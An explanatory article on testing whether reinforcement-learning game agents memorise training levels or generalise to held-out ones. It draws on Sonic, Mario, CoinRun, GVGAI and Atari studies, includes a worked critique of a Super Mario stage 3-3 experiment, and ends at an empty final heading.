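# Testing zero-shot generalisation in reinforcement learning with held-out levels: memorisation or learned behaviour

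## What a held-out level is meant to show

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Researchers often test agents on video games because a game comes with a score and a computer can play it millions of times. An agent that clears every level it practised on may have learned how to play the game, or it may have learned very little beyond those particular levels.

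To find out whether an agent has memorised its training levels or learned behaviour that carries over to new ones, researchers keep one or more levels, called held-out levels, out of training and then run the finished agent on them. The test is "zero-shot" if the agent does no further learning on those levels.

### How an agent learns a platform game

In a platform game such as Sonic the Hedgehog, the player runs mostly to the right, jumping over gaps and enemies, until the level ends. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) turned three Sonic games into a benchmark with a typical set-up. About fifteen times per second of game time, the agent receives an observation, which is a colour image 320 pixels wide and 224 tall, and responds with an action, which is a combination of console buttons. Only eight combinations matter much in Sonic, including left, right and jump. The game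 then moves on by four frames and returns a reward, a number that is positive if the character has moved right and negative if it has moved left.

An episode is one attempt at a level. In the Sonic benchmark, it ends when the character reaches the end of the level, loses a life or uses up 4,500 steps, roughly five minutes of play. The return is the total reward collected in an episode. Nichol and colleagues scaled the rewards so that completing any level earns 9,000 for distance, plus up to 1,000 for speed. PyPI's *Super Mario Bros. for OpenAI Gym* describes a similar scheme that rewards moving right and penalises clock ticks and deaths.

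The agent's policy is its rule for turning observations into actions. It is usually written π(a|s), the probability of action a in situation s. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes those probabilities from the pixels. Early in training, the button presses are close to random. The learning algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the network so that actions followed by high returns become more probable. Designers often give the network several recent frames at once. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains that this lets the agent detect which way things are moving.

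The agent's input has no labels to distinguish a pit from a cloud, and training reinforces any use of the pixels that raises the return on the training levels.

### Why the training score is not enough

For years, researchers mostly reported scores from the environments their agents had trained in. This made some sense because much of reinforcement learning grew up around an agent that keeps learning in one environment, with no separate test stage. Machado and colleagues recommended average performance late in training as the standard measure for Atari games. But the practice would look odd to anyone who builds image classifiers, which are routinely tested on unseen examples. Nichol and colleagues called it a tendency to "train on the test set". Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) observed in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the game CoinRun, that agents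 often fail badly on an eleventh level after mastering ten.

The weakness was easy to exploit in Atari games. In the original test platform, every game began in the same state and the same button presses always had the same outcome. Machado and colleagues describe an algorithm, the Brute, that searches for a good sequence of actions and repeats the best one found so far. It averaged 6,909 points in the game Asterix, against 3,501 for DQN, a well-known neural-network agent. It did very badly at some other games, but under an earlier scoring protocol it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

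One might hope that a neural network trained on many different levels would be forced to learn something better. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with small grid mazes in which the agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones. The best possible return was 2.1. They varied the number of training mazes and then tried the agents on mazes from outside the training set. These are the average returns of the top three agents with a convolutional network (the usual kind for images), on the easiest type of maze:

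| Training mazes | Return on training mazes | Return on held-out mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The agents trained on ten mazes had learned almost nothing useful outside those mazes, even though all four groups of agents look equally good from the middle column alone.

A second experiment showed that such networks can memorise. In the training mazes, Zhang and colleagues flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability one half and kept the result fixed for each maze. An object's appearance then carried no information about its value, so agents could do well only by remembering individual mazes. With 1,000 of these mazes, the agents still reached 2.0 in training but scored about −0.1 on held-out mazes.

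Watching the agent play may not help either. For *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), researchers added "hint pixels" to the top of Atari frames, encoding the move that an expert agent would probably make. They trained one set of agents with real hints and another with random ones. Both sets reached or passed human scores, and the researchers could not tell them apart by their behaviour. (These agents learned by imitating the expert, so this is a constructed case, but the difficulty for an observer is the same.)

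### A family of levels, and the generalisation gap

Researchers need a description that covers many levels to say precisely what the agent should generalise over. They usually describe a single level as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function and a distribution over starting states.

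Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, extended this to a family. Their contextual Markov decision process is a tuple (C, S, A, M), where C is a set of contexts and M assigns to each context c its own decision process:

$$M(c) = (S, A, p^c, r^c, \mu^c)$$

Here p^c gives the transition probabilities, r^c the rewards and μ^c the starting states. The states and actions carry no superscript because all contexts share them. Hallak and colleagues were thinking of website visitors, whose age or location would be the context. In a platform game, c fixes the layout. The buttons are the same in every layout, but holding "right" at a given spot leads onto solid ground under one value of c and into a pit under another. The context changes only between episodes.

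If a program generates the levels, c can be the level seed, the number from which the generator builds a particular level. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) treats Procgen, a suite of generated games, this way. In the Sonic benchmark, the game, zone and act together identify a level. The same formalism covers changes unrelated to layout. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), the context sets physical properties such as gravity and friction. *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew, 2025) adapts the formalism to agents with several rewards at once.

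The definition does not specify whether the agent observes c. A Mario agent normally receives no stage number, but the picture it receives is often enough to identify the training level.

For a zero-shot test, the experimenter chooses separate sets of training and test levels. The agent learns on the training levels for a fixed amount of play, and then learning stops. The definition used by Kirk and colleagues allows a policy with memory to adjust to what it has met earlier in the same episode, but it excludes any training on the test levels or any data from them beforehand. The main Sonic scores are not zero-shot by this definition, because Nichol and colleagues let each algorithm learn for a million steps on every test level.

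The generalisation gap compares the two sets. With N training levels c₁ to c_N and K held-out levels d₁ to d_K, it is

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(\pi, c_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} R(\pi, d_j)$$

where R(π, c) is the expected return of policy π on level c, in practice an average over many episodes. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, use this form with random seeds in place of levels. A success rate can stand in for the return. In the maze table above, the gap shrinks from 2.2 with ten training mazes to zero with 10,000.

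The gap between training and held-out scores is easy to misuse. An agent that presses buttons at random has a gap of about zero because it does equally badly on both sets of levels. Easy held-out levels shrink the gap and hard ones widen it, whatever the agent has learned. The gap also means little if the two sets give rewards on different scales, a problem that the Sonic benchmark reduces by making the total reward for distance the same in every level. Suppose one agent scores 9,000 on its training levels and 6,000 on held-out ones, and another scores 3,000 and 2,900. The second agent has a much smaller gap but is clearly the worse player. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the gap in addition to the held-out score, not as a replacement for it.

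Some researchers measure the gap in other quantities. *Before We Adapt* (2026) studies world models, which are networks that predict what the environment will do next. It divides the prediction error in a new context by the average error in training and takes the base-10 logarithm, so a value of 1 means the error is ten times the training average.

### Three ways to clear the same pit

"Memorisation" can mean more than one thing. In a hypothetical training level, the ground is flat except for a single pit, which the character reaches at the thirtieth decision. A brown hill in the background slides off the left edge of the screen at the same moment. Three agents clear the pit every time.

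The first is doing action replay. It has stored the sequence "run for twenty-nine decisions, then jump" and would press the same buttons if the screen were black.

The second uses the screen, but what it has learned is specific to this level. It recognises the level by the brown hill and jumps when the hill disappears. This is level recognition, in which the agent identifies a training level from its pixels and plays the response it learned for that level.

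The third jumps when the edge of a pit is close. That is transferable behaviour, since the same response works wherever a pit appears.

On the training level all three agents jump at the same moment and earn the same return. A held-out level can keep the same hill but move the pit so that the character reaches it at the fortieth decision. The replaying agent still jumps at the thirtieth, lands on flat ground and runs into the pit. The recognising agent does the same, because the hill still leaves the screen at the thirtieth decision. Only the third agent gets across. The held-out level therefore distinguishes transferable behaviour from the other two, but it cannot distinguish action replay from level recognition. That takes other checks, such as disturbing the timing of the actions or changing the background.

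Real agents do pick up cues of this kind. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 Sonic levels and used saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard, along with clouds and background textures. An agent shown only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000. When Song and colleagues blacked out the scoreboard during training, the average return on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another, where separate training runs typically differed by about 40. The improvement looks real but modest, so the scoreboard was at most part of what limited these agents' performance on unseen levels.

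An agent that reads a timer falls between the two forms of memorisation, because it depends on pixels but uses them as a clock, which is close to action replay. *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version of Pong with no randomness and a progress bar that counts frames. In principle, an agent could play this version from the bar alone, but that strategy would fail if the starting position changed.

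A single agent can also combine memorisation with learned behaviour. In one version of the maze experiments, Zhang and colleagues flipped each object's reward with a probability of only 20 percent. With 1,000 training mazes, the convolutional agents earned 2.0 in training, which they could hardly have done without remembering many of the flipped rewards. On held-out mazes with no flipped rewards they earned 1.1, about half the maximum and far more than the −0.1 earned by agents trained on fully scrambled rewards. This suggests that the same network had learned the general rule imperfectly and had also memorised many exceptions to it.

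Zhang and colleagues compare memorised play to human "muscle memories", practised movements that are efficient until something small changes. Their example is a bicycle with reversed steering, which an experienced rider can take months to learn to ride. A platform-game agent might likewise jump over any pit it meets but still rely on a memorised rhythm to get past one awkward enemy. It therefore makes more sense to ask how much of an agent's play transfers than whether the agent memorised its training levels.

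### Four possible outcomes

A held-out test produces two scores, and each can be high or low. What counts as high depends on the game. The scale runs from the random floor, which is the return of an agent that picks actions uniformly at random on the same levels, to the best achievable return.

| Training levels | Held-out levels | What it suggests at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Transferable behaviour, at least for levels like these |
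| High | Low | Possible memorisation |
| Low | Low | Underfitting: the agent never learned to play its training levels well |
| Low | High | Easier held-out levels, chance or a mistake in the test |

The low-low row is the easiest to misread as memorisation. An agent that had memorised its training levels would do well on them, so if it does badly there too, the first thing to explain is why training failed. Zhang and colleagues mention two possible reasons: the agent may have explored too little to find a better strategy, or the learning algorithm may have settled on a poor solution. However, a low average training score can include a few levels that the agent plays perfectly from memory, which would show up in the scores for each level.

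Only the high-low row looks like memorisation, and even those scores could have other causes. An agent that reliably jumps every pit in training will still fall if the held-out pit is wider than any it has met. It would then be in the same row as an agent that replays stored button presses.

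## A worked case: Super Mario Bros. with stage 3-3 left out

The original Super Mario Bros. has 32 levels, called stages, in eight worlds of four. Teoh and colleagues trained agents on 31 of them and held out stage 3-3 for a zero-shot test. The agents scored close to zero on it. The researchers took this to suggest that the agents had "memorized stage-specific sequences" rather than learned behaviour that works on a new stage.

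But the agents also scored low on the stages they had trained on, so the near-zero result is harder to interpret than it looks.

### How the experiment worked

The Mario test was a small part of a larger project on agents with several objectives. Each step returns separate rewards for moving forward, collecting coins and raising the game score by stomping on enemies or breaking bricks. The agent's input is the screen image. Teoh and colleagues adapted their environments from an existing collection. Its Mario entry, the Farama Foundation's *MO-Supermario*, supplies colour frames 240 pixels tall and 256 wide and has five rewards, including penalties for elapsed time and for dying. The experiment's three objectives include neither penalty, and reaching the end of the stage is not a separate objective.

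The objectives can conflict, because a detour for coins uses up time that Mario could have spent moving forward. There may therefore be no single best policy, so a multi-objective algorithm learns a set of policies with different trade-offs. Teoh and colleagues tested three such algorithms, GPI-LS, PCN and Envelope, on Mario. They also ran SAC, a standard single-reward algorithm, with a reward that combined forward movement with penalties for time and death.

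Envelope, one of these algorithms, is described in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019). It uses a single network that receives the observation and a list of weights expressing how much each objective matters. For each action, the network estimates the future reward on every objective separately. When the algorithm updates an estimate, it searches for the best continuation across other weightings as well as across actions, so experience gathered under one set of preferences can help under another.

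Each algorithm had five training runs of 3 million steps each, with episodes limited to 2,000 steps. After every episode, the next stage was drawn at random from the 31 training stages. According to its PyPI documentation, the underlying Mario package makes this easy because it can draw stages from any list the experimenter supplies.

Teoh and colleagues then evaluated the agents on the held-out stage, 3-3, and seven training stages: 1-2, 3-2, 4-3, 5-2, 5-3, 7-3 and 8-1. They used 32 evaluation episodes, compared with 100 in their other environments, to keep the running time under 72 hours. An equal split across the eight stages would give each only four episodes.

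They chose 3-3 because it combines visual features of stages 3-2, 4-3 and 5-3. An agent that had learned to respond to what is on the screen should therefore find much of 3-3 familiar, while an agent with a separate routine for each stage would have none for 3-3. *Zero-Shot Transfer in Imitation Learning* (2023) describes a Mario test with a stricter condition, training an expert agent on stages 8-1, 8-2 and 8-3 and transferring to 2-1, a stage whose elements all occur in the training stages. A held-out stage that shares only some features with the training stages can still contain something new.

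### How the score works

With three objectives, an agent's result on a stage is a set of points in three-dimensional space, one for each policy it has learned. Teoh and colleagues reduce this set to one number, the normalised hypervolume generalisation ratio (NHGR), as follows:

1. Find the best trade-offs available on the stage. These form the Pareto front: the results that no other policy can match on every objective while beating them on at least one. If nobody knows the true front, the best results of specialist agents, each trained on one stage alone, serve as an approximation.
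2. Take the lowest and highest value of each objective along that front. Rescale the agent's results so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
3. Draw a box from the corner (0, 0, 0) to each of the agent's rescaled points. The total volume inside these boxes, counting any overlap once, is the normalised hypervolume.
4. Divide by the normalised hypervolume of the Pareto front itself.

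In symbols, the rescaled value of objective i on stage c is

$$x_i = \frac{v_i - v_{c,i}^{\min}}{v_{c,i}^{\max} - v_{c,i}^{\min}}$$

and the ratio is

$$\text{NHGR}_c = \frac{\text{volume covered by the agent's points}}{\text{volume covered by the Pareto front}}$$

A score of 1 means that the agent covers as much volume as the best known trade-offs.

Suppose an agent has one policy, which reaches the middle of the range on all three objectives. Its box has a volume of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or an eighth of the cube. If the policy instead collected only the minimum number of coins, the volume would be 0.5 × 0 × 0.5 = 0.

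An extra policy helps only if it covers volume that the others don't. A policy at (0.8, 0.5, 0.2) and another at (0.2, 0.5, 0.8) each have a box of volume 0.08. The boxes overlap by 0.02, so together they cover 0.14.

The final division corrects for stages where even the best trade-offs leave much of the cube empty. Teoh and colleagues give an example from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with two objectives. In the robot's "Hard" setting, GPI-LS had a normalised hypervolume of 0.065 but a ratio of 0.10, which implies that the best known trade-offs filled only about 0.65 of the available area.

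The multiplication makes this a severe score. The minimum on each scale is the lowest value among the best trade-offs, not the score of a bad or random player. If the fastest way through a stage collects no coins, the minimum for coins is zero. An agent that sprints to the flag without touching a coin then scores zero for the stage, unless another of its policies picks some up. To avoid a related problem, Teoh and colleagues chose evaluation stages that offer some reward on every objective, because otherwise the hypervolume would be zero whatever the agent did.

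They also report a second measure, the expected utility generalisation ratio, which adds the objectives together instead of multiplying them. It draws 100 sets of weights, each summing to 1, and finds the agent's best weighted total for each set. It then divides the average of those totals by the same average for the Pareto front. These are the mean results on Mario:

| Algorithm | Hypervolume ratio | Utility ratio |
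|---|---|---|
| GPI-LS | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Envelope | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| PCN | 0.04 | 0.40 |

GPI-LS scores three times as high as PCN on the hypervolume ratio but only slightly higher on the utility ratio. The way the ratios are calculated would produce roughly this difference between them for a mediocre player. If every objective in a stage ran from 0 to 1 and a perfect policy reached 1 on all of them, an agent halfway up each scale would get 0.125 on the hypervolume ratio and 0.5 on the utility ratio, close to the 0.12 and 0.47 of GPI-LS. An agent that reached 0.8 for forward movement and 0.5 for game score but found no coins would get 0 on the hypervolume ratio and about 0.43 on the utility ratio.

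A near-zero hypervolume ratio on stage 3-3 could therefore come from an agent that falls into the first pit or from one that covers most of the stage but misses the coins, and these would be very different findings about generalisation.

The utility ratio does not rescale the objectives, so an objective that produces large numbers can dominate the total. A value of 0.47 therefore does not mean that the agent played about half as well as possible.

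### Did the agents learn their training stages?

GPI-LS achieved the best overall result on Mario, an interquartile mean of 0.07. This average leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores so that a few extreme results do not distort it. The scores come from all eight evaluation stages, seven of which the agents had trained on.

The ordinary mean for GPI-LS was 0.12. Even if its score on stage 3-3 were zero, its mean over the seven training stages would be only about 0.14 (0.12 × 8/7). The average gap between the training stages and the held-out stage was therefore at most about 0.14, on a scale with a maximum of 1. This looks much more like the low-low outcome (underfitting, with low scores on both training and held-out stages) than high-low (high scores on training stages only).

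The severity of the metric only partly explains the low scores. GPI-LS reached an interquartile mean of 0.66 in the benchmark's lunar-landing game, even though that game has four objectives and therefore one more factor to multiply. The best algorithm scored at least 0.28 in each of the five environments other than Mario. Something about Mario was unusually hard for these agents, including on stages they had practised.

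The training budget is an obvious possible explanation. Three million steps divided among 31 stages is about 97,000 steps per stage. With episodes capped at 2,000 steps, that is enough for 48 full-length attempts at each stage, or more if Mario dies early. The split was probably uneven, because the random draw gave each stage a similar number of episodes, and stages where Mario died quickly would have supplied fewer steps. By comparison, the example command in the GitHub code for training Envelope on Mario has a setting for a single stage.

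An agent that learns transferable behaviour can use all 3 million steps, because a jump learned on one stage helps on the others. An agent that memorises has to learn each stage separately, from about 97,000 steps. The small number of steps per stage is a reason to expect poor play, but also a reason to doubt that the agents successfully memorised many stages.

Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026), in *Stack more levels*, may have seen a similar effect at a much larger scale. They trained Mario agents on between 100 and 50,000 generated levels, always for the same total number of steps, and tested them on 1,000 held-out levels. A level counted as won if the agent reached the goal in any of ten attempts. Agents with a bonus for killing enemies won 22 percent of the held-out levels after training on 100 levels and 82 percent after training on 10,000, but only 68 percent after training on 50,000.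 Arimura and colleagues suggest that the larger pool may have left too few visits to each level for this riskier style of play. But agents with a bonus for coins and power-ups kept improving, and won 86 percent after training on 50,000. Evidently an agent can learn to play with few visits to each level, if what it learns on one level carries over to the rest.

Other features of the Mario experiment made underfitting more likely. These algorithms learn repeatedly from a store of past experience. For Mario, the store held 100,000 steps, a tenth of its size in the other environments and only enough for 50 full-length episodes, or fewer than two per training stage. Teoh and colleagues also had too little computing power to tune the algorithms thoroughly, so they stayed close to settings that had worked for agents trained in a single environment.

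Their analysis of why multi-objective algorithms fail gives another explanation that applies directly to GPI-LS. The algorithm keeps the policies that appear best and discards the rest. If some stages give higher rewards than others, it keeps policies that do well on the easy or generous stages and discards those needed on harder ones. The agent can end up with policies that suit only a few stages, even if it never memorised a sequence of button presses.

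Underfitting does not explain all the results. GPI-LS has 40 scores, from five runs on eight stages. Their interquartile mean is 0.07 and their ordinary mean is 0.12, so the ten highest must average roughly 0.3. Some runs evidently learned some stages much better than others, and memorisation remains possible for those. Teoh and colleagues sensibly plotted the results for 3-3 beside those for three similar training stages. However, a drop on 3-3 would be consistent with either memorisation or partial learning, because an agent that has only partly learned to jump will do better on stages where it has practised.

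### What kind of memorisation was possible?

Playing "stage-specific sequences" would have required level recognition, although the phrase suggests action replay. The stage changed at random after every episode, so the agent would have had to identify the stage from its pixels at least once to know which sequence to play. An agent that ignored the screen could have used one crude routine everywhere, such as running right and jumping constantly, but that would not be specific to any stage.

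Teoh and colleagues write that because there are only 32 stages, an agent can work out which one it is in from its observations "with enough training". They say this in defence of the benchmark, to show that the screen contains the information an agent needs to act well on every stage. It also means that a large enough network could learn each of the 31 training stages as a separate problem.

The remark is about what an agent could do under a condition that these agents may not have met, so it is not evidence that they recognised their stages. Recognition would not have helped on stage 3-3, which was left out of training. It might even have hurt, if an agent mistook 3-3 for a similar-looking stage and played the routine for that stage.

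### What would have settled the question

The experiment shows that training on three similar-looking stages, with this budget, did not teach these algorithms to balance the three objectives on 3-3. This negative result is useful, but it concerns a single held-out stage and does not show why the agents failed.

The most informative addition would have been a control group of agents trained with the same algorithms for the same 3 million steps on all 32 stages, including 3-3. Each stage would then get about 94,000 steps, almost the same as before. If these agents also scored near zero on 3-3, leaving the stage out of training could not have caused the low score. If they did much better, practice on 3-3 must have made the difference, and memorisation would become a serious candidate explanation.

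Two simpler measurements would also have helped: the distance covered and the share of attempts that reached the flag, reported for 3-3 and each of its lookalikes. Readers could then have distinguished an agent that dies at the first obstacle from one that runs past the coins. The same figures for an agent pressing random buttons would have shown whether the trained agents had learned anything that helped on 3-3.

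A longer training run, with regular evaluations on both the training stages and 3-3, could have tested the two explanations against each other. If underfitting was the problem, scores on 3-3 should begin to rise as the agents get better at 3-2, 4-3 and 5-3. If the agents were memorising, they would learn to play those three stages well but still score near zero on 3-3. That second result could also occur if 3-3 is harder than the three similar stages, so its difficulty would need to be checked. The results of Arimura and colleagues also suggest that 31 stages may be too few for any amount of extra training to help much. Their agents trained on 100 levels won only 9 to 22 percent of held-out levels, depending on the agents' style of play, even with ten attempts at each level.

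## Choosing which levels to hold out, and how many

A game like Super Mario Bros. has a few dozen hand-made levels and no level generator. Holding out a level leaves one fewer for training, so researchers have a reason to hold out very few, or only one, as in the test on stage 3-3. How much such a test reveals depends on how many levels are held out and how they differ from the training levels.

### What can differ between levels

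Kirk and colleagues distinguish four ways levels can differ: in their layout or starting position, in their dynamics (such as icy ground or stronger gravity), in their appearance, and in what earns reward. Of the 55 environments in their survey, 42 vary the layout or starting state but only 19 vary the dynamics, which are harder to program. Changes of reward need special care, because if coins start to reduce the score and nothing on the screen indicates it, even a skilled agent will collect them.

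In hand-made games, a new part of the game usually brings new scenery along with new layouts. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) varied scenery separately from layout. The study used 20 unpublished games, each with 6 to 12 fixed levels and ten visual styles that redraw the objects, swap the colours and rearrange the screen without changing the rules. When only the style changed, the success rates of small neural networks that had learned the training levels fell by 34 to 79 percentage points on those same levels. Such an agent would fail a new level with new scenery even if it could handle the layout.

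The starting position can mislead in the same way. In *Odysseus*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and writes text, to play Super Mario Land. They excluded two of the game's 12 levels because the controls differ, trained on the first five of the remaining ten and held out the other five. From the start of the training levels, the trained model travelled 5.6 times as far as the original. On the held-out levels, it travelled only 41.5 percent farther than the original.

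The change of starting position probably explains most of what looks like a large generalisation gap. The held-out tests began from ten hand-picked positions in each level, and the improvement from hand-picked positions in the *training* levels was just 32.2 percent.

### Familiar elements or new ones

A held-out level can rearrange elements the agent has seen in training or introduce new ones. Suppose the training levels have either wide pits and slow enemies or narrow pits and fast enemies. A level with wide pits and fast enemies is a new combination of familiar elements, which Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation. A pit wider than any in training requires extrapolation, and so does a new type of enemy. The new enemy is usually harder still because it isn't just a larger or faster version of something the agent has seen.

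A rearranged level tests for memorisation better than a level with an unfamiliar enemy. An agent with a real skill should cope with the rearrangement, but many skilled agents would fail against the unfamiliar enemy.

It is hard to judge by eye how difficult a change will be for an agent. In *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing*, Balla, Lucas and Perez-Liebana (2020) trained agents on one or two levels of simple arcade games with five levels each. In Aliens, a game similar to Space Invaders, the second level has slightly faster aliens in a new colour. The later levels mainly move or remove the bases, which kill the player on contact. After training on the first level alone, one agent won 70 percent of its attempts on the second level and none on the fourth. Another agent with a slightly different network won 35 percent on the second and 65 percent on the fourth.

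Even a careful choice of familiar elements does not guarantee transfer. The Mario transfer from stages 8-1, 8-2 and 8-3 to 2-1 in *Zero-Shot Transfer in Imitation Learning*, which used a version of the game with simplified graphics, produced these average rewards:

| Agent | Reward |
|---|---|
| Random buttons | 353 |
| Trained on the three source stages, tested on 2-1 | 556 |
| Trained on 2-1 itself | 1,726 |

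The transferred agent closed only about 15 percent of the gap between random play and the agent trained on 2-1. It was trained on just three stages, so this is weak evidence about how well an agent trained on more stages would do.

A level's place in the game also matters. Lehmann held out every second level, counting back from the last, and reported the final level separately from those in the middle. If a game gets steadily harder, a middle level has easier and harder neighbours in the training set, while the final level may be harder than any training level. The trained networks solved at most 11 percent of episodes on the held-out levels. Lehmann also trained the same network with the held-out levels included, and it could then play them, so the network was not simply too small.

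### Sonic: one act from each of 11 zones

The Sonic benchmark has a well-designed split. Its three games consist of zones, and most zones contain several acts, which share textures and objects but have different layouts. Nichol and colleagues randomly chose 11 zones with more than one act, held out one random act from each, and left the other 47 acts for training. Every held-out act has at least one other act from its zone in the training set, so the test levels mostly rearrange familiar textures and objects. The random draw also prevents researchers from favouring levels that suit their method.

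The headline scores, however, are not zero-shot. The million steps of practice that each algorithm had on each held-out act amount to about 18.5 hours of game time. Four human players had two hours on the training levels and then one hour on each held-out act. The scores are averages over the whole period on the held-out acts, so they include early mistakes:

| Player | Learned on the training levels first? | Average score |
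|---|---|---|
| Humans | Two hours of practice | 7,438 |
| PPO | Yes | 3,128 |
| Rainbow | Yes | 2,969 |
| Rainbow | No | 2,749 |
| PPO | No | 1,489 |

PPO and Rainbow are standard learning algorithms. "Joint" PPO, which trained on all 47 training levels together, scored about twice as much as PPO trained from scratch. The earlier training helped, but it may have let the agent learn the new act faster rather than play it well at first sight.

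Nichol and colleagues found that joint PPO's zero-shot score rose little after the first few million training steps, although the agent needed hundreds of millions to finish learning the training levels. Even the score after practice on the held-out acts stopped improving at about 50 million steps. Most of the training therefore improved play only on the training levels. Nichol and colleagues acknowledge that mastering a Sonic level involves some memorisation, so a test that allows practice can favour algorithms that memorise quickly.

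The results also varied widely between acts. Joint PPO scored 8,769 on Green Hill Act 2 but 1,250 on Hydrocity Act 1. It beat Rainbow, which had no prior training, on six of the 11 acts and lost on the other five. If only one act had been held out, the choice of act would have decided which algorithm looked better.

### Training on two levels out of five

The General Video Game AI learning competition gives entrants two levels of each game and hides three. Balla and colleagues reproduced this set-up and also tried different pairs of training levels. Here are the win rates for A2C, the basic version of their algorithm, in two of the games:

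| Game | Training levels | Win rates on training levels | Win rates on held-out levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zelda | 1st and 2nd | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Zelda | 1st and 5th | 72%, 77% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Seaquest | 1st and 2nd | 88%, 82% | 70%, 15%, 10% |
| Seaquest | 1st and 4th | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

Changing one training level changes the apparent diagnosis in Zelda from underfitting to memorisation. In Seaquest, the same kind of change takes the agent from often failing on two held-out levels to winning every time.

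Balla and colleagues attribute the Zelda failure to the second level, where three types of enemy moving at different speeds made learning too difficult. In Seaquest, a submarine earns a large reward for rescuing four divers at once. The fourth level releases divers five times as often, which makes the reward much easier to discover. The perfect Seaquest result leaves out the one training run of three that failed to learn, so it overstates how reliable the method is.

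One Missile Command level shows why researchers should inspect held-out levels before using them. The player loses when missiles destroy all the cities, but the fifth level has more cities than missiles, so everyone wins. Agents trained on the first two levels had an average win rate of 60 percent across all five, but almost all of those wins came from the two training levels and the fifth. They won at most 2 percent of attempts on the third and fourth levels.

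### Atari game modes

Many Atari games have built-in variants that change a few details, and these can serve as held-out levels. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, trained DQN agents on the default version of four games for 50 million frames and then tested them on nine other variants. They also trained new agents from scratch on each variant for the same number of frames, and recorded the score from repeating the best single action throughout. Four of the variants show how useful these comparisons are:

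| Held-out variant | Zero-shot score | Trained on the variant | Best single action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, some cars change speed | 15.8 | 29.9 | 7.5 |
| Freeway, more and faster traffic | 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Freeway, the same traffic and a harsher collision penalty | 0.1 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Breakout, mostly invisible bricks | 43.4 | 67.6 | 1.8 |

In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. When the only change was that some cars sped up and slowed down, the agent scored about half as much as one trained on that variant. Some of what it had learned carried over, but much of its skill depended on the original traffic.

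In the third row, an agent trained on that variant also scored zero, so the low zero-shot score is not evidence of memorisation. In Breakout, by contrast, the agent's zero-shot score was almost two thirds of the specialist's and far above the score from repeating any single action. Readers need the comparison columns to tell these cases apart.

### How much evidence one level provides

A single held-out level can establish little about how well an agent generalises. In CoinRun, a game with generated levels, agents solved 66.6 percent of new levels after training on 100 levels and 97.8 percent after training on 16,000. If a researcher tested one of these two agents, without knowing which, on one randomly drawn level, a success would be only weak evidence that it was the better agent, because the other would also succeed about two-thirds of the time.

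If it passes, the evidence favours the better agent by the ratio of the two probabilities of passing:

$$\frac{0.978}{0.666} \approx 1.5$$

If it fails, the evidence favours the worse agent by the ratio of the two probabilities of failing:

$$\frac{1-0.666}{1-0.978} = \frac{0.334}{0.022} \approx 15$$

A researcher who began with even odds would be about 60 percent confident of having the better agent after a pass, and about 94 percent confident of having the worse one after a failure. Seven passes in a row would provide about as much evidence as one failure. But even the worse agent passes two times out of three, so a single test will usually produce a pass, which is the less informative result.

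Estimating an agent's success rate takes many more levels. With K randomly drawn levels and one attempt at each, the 95 percent margin of error for a true rate p is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

Estimating a rate of 67 percent with a margin of 5 percentage points requires about 340 held-out levels. No classic platform game has that many hand-made levels. The margin would be about 28 points with 11 levels, as in the Sonic split, and about 3 points with the 1,000 generated Mario levels that Arimura and colleagues used.

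Playing the same level more often is a poor substitute. If the agent makes n attempts at each level and p_j is its chance of success on level j, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(p_j)}{K} + \frac{\text{E}[\,p_j(1-p_j)\,]}{Kn}$$

More attempts shrink only the second term, which comes from luck within a level, and leave the first, which comes from differences between levels, unchanged. A hundred attempts at stage 3-3 would give a precise score for that stage, but K would still be 1.

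The Sonic results show how large this first term can be. Nichol and colleagues report an average score of 3,128 for joint PPO, with a margin of 117 across training runs. Its scores on the 11 acts have a standard deviation of about 2,300. If the acts are a random sample from a large family of similar levels, the standard error from the choice of levels is about 700 (2,300/√11), six times the published margin.

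Arimura and colleagues' statistical model gives each held-out level its own difficulty, which raises or lowers every agent's chance of winning there, and treats those difficulties as random draws. Testing all agents on the same levels also helps when comparing them, because a hard level then counts against every agent. Comparing two agents can therefore take fewer levels than accurately estimating either agent's success rate.

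### Why a hand-picked level is weaker evidence

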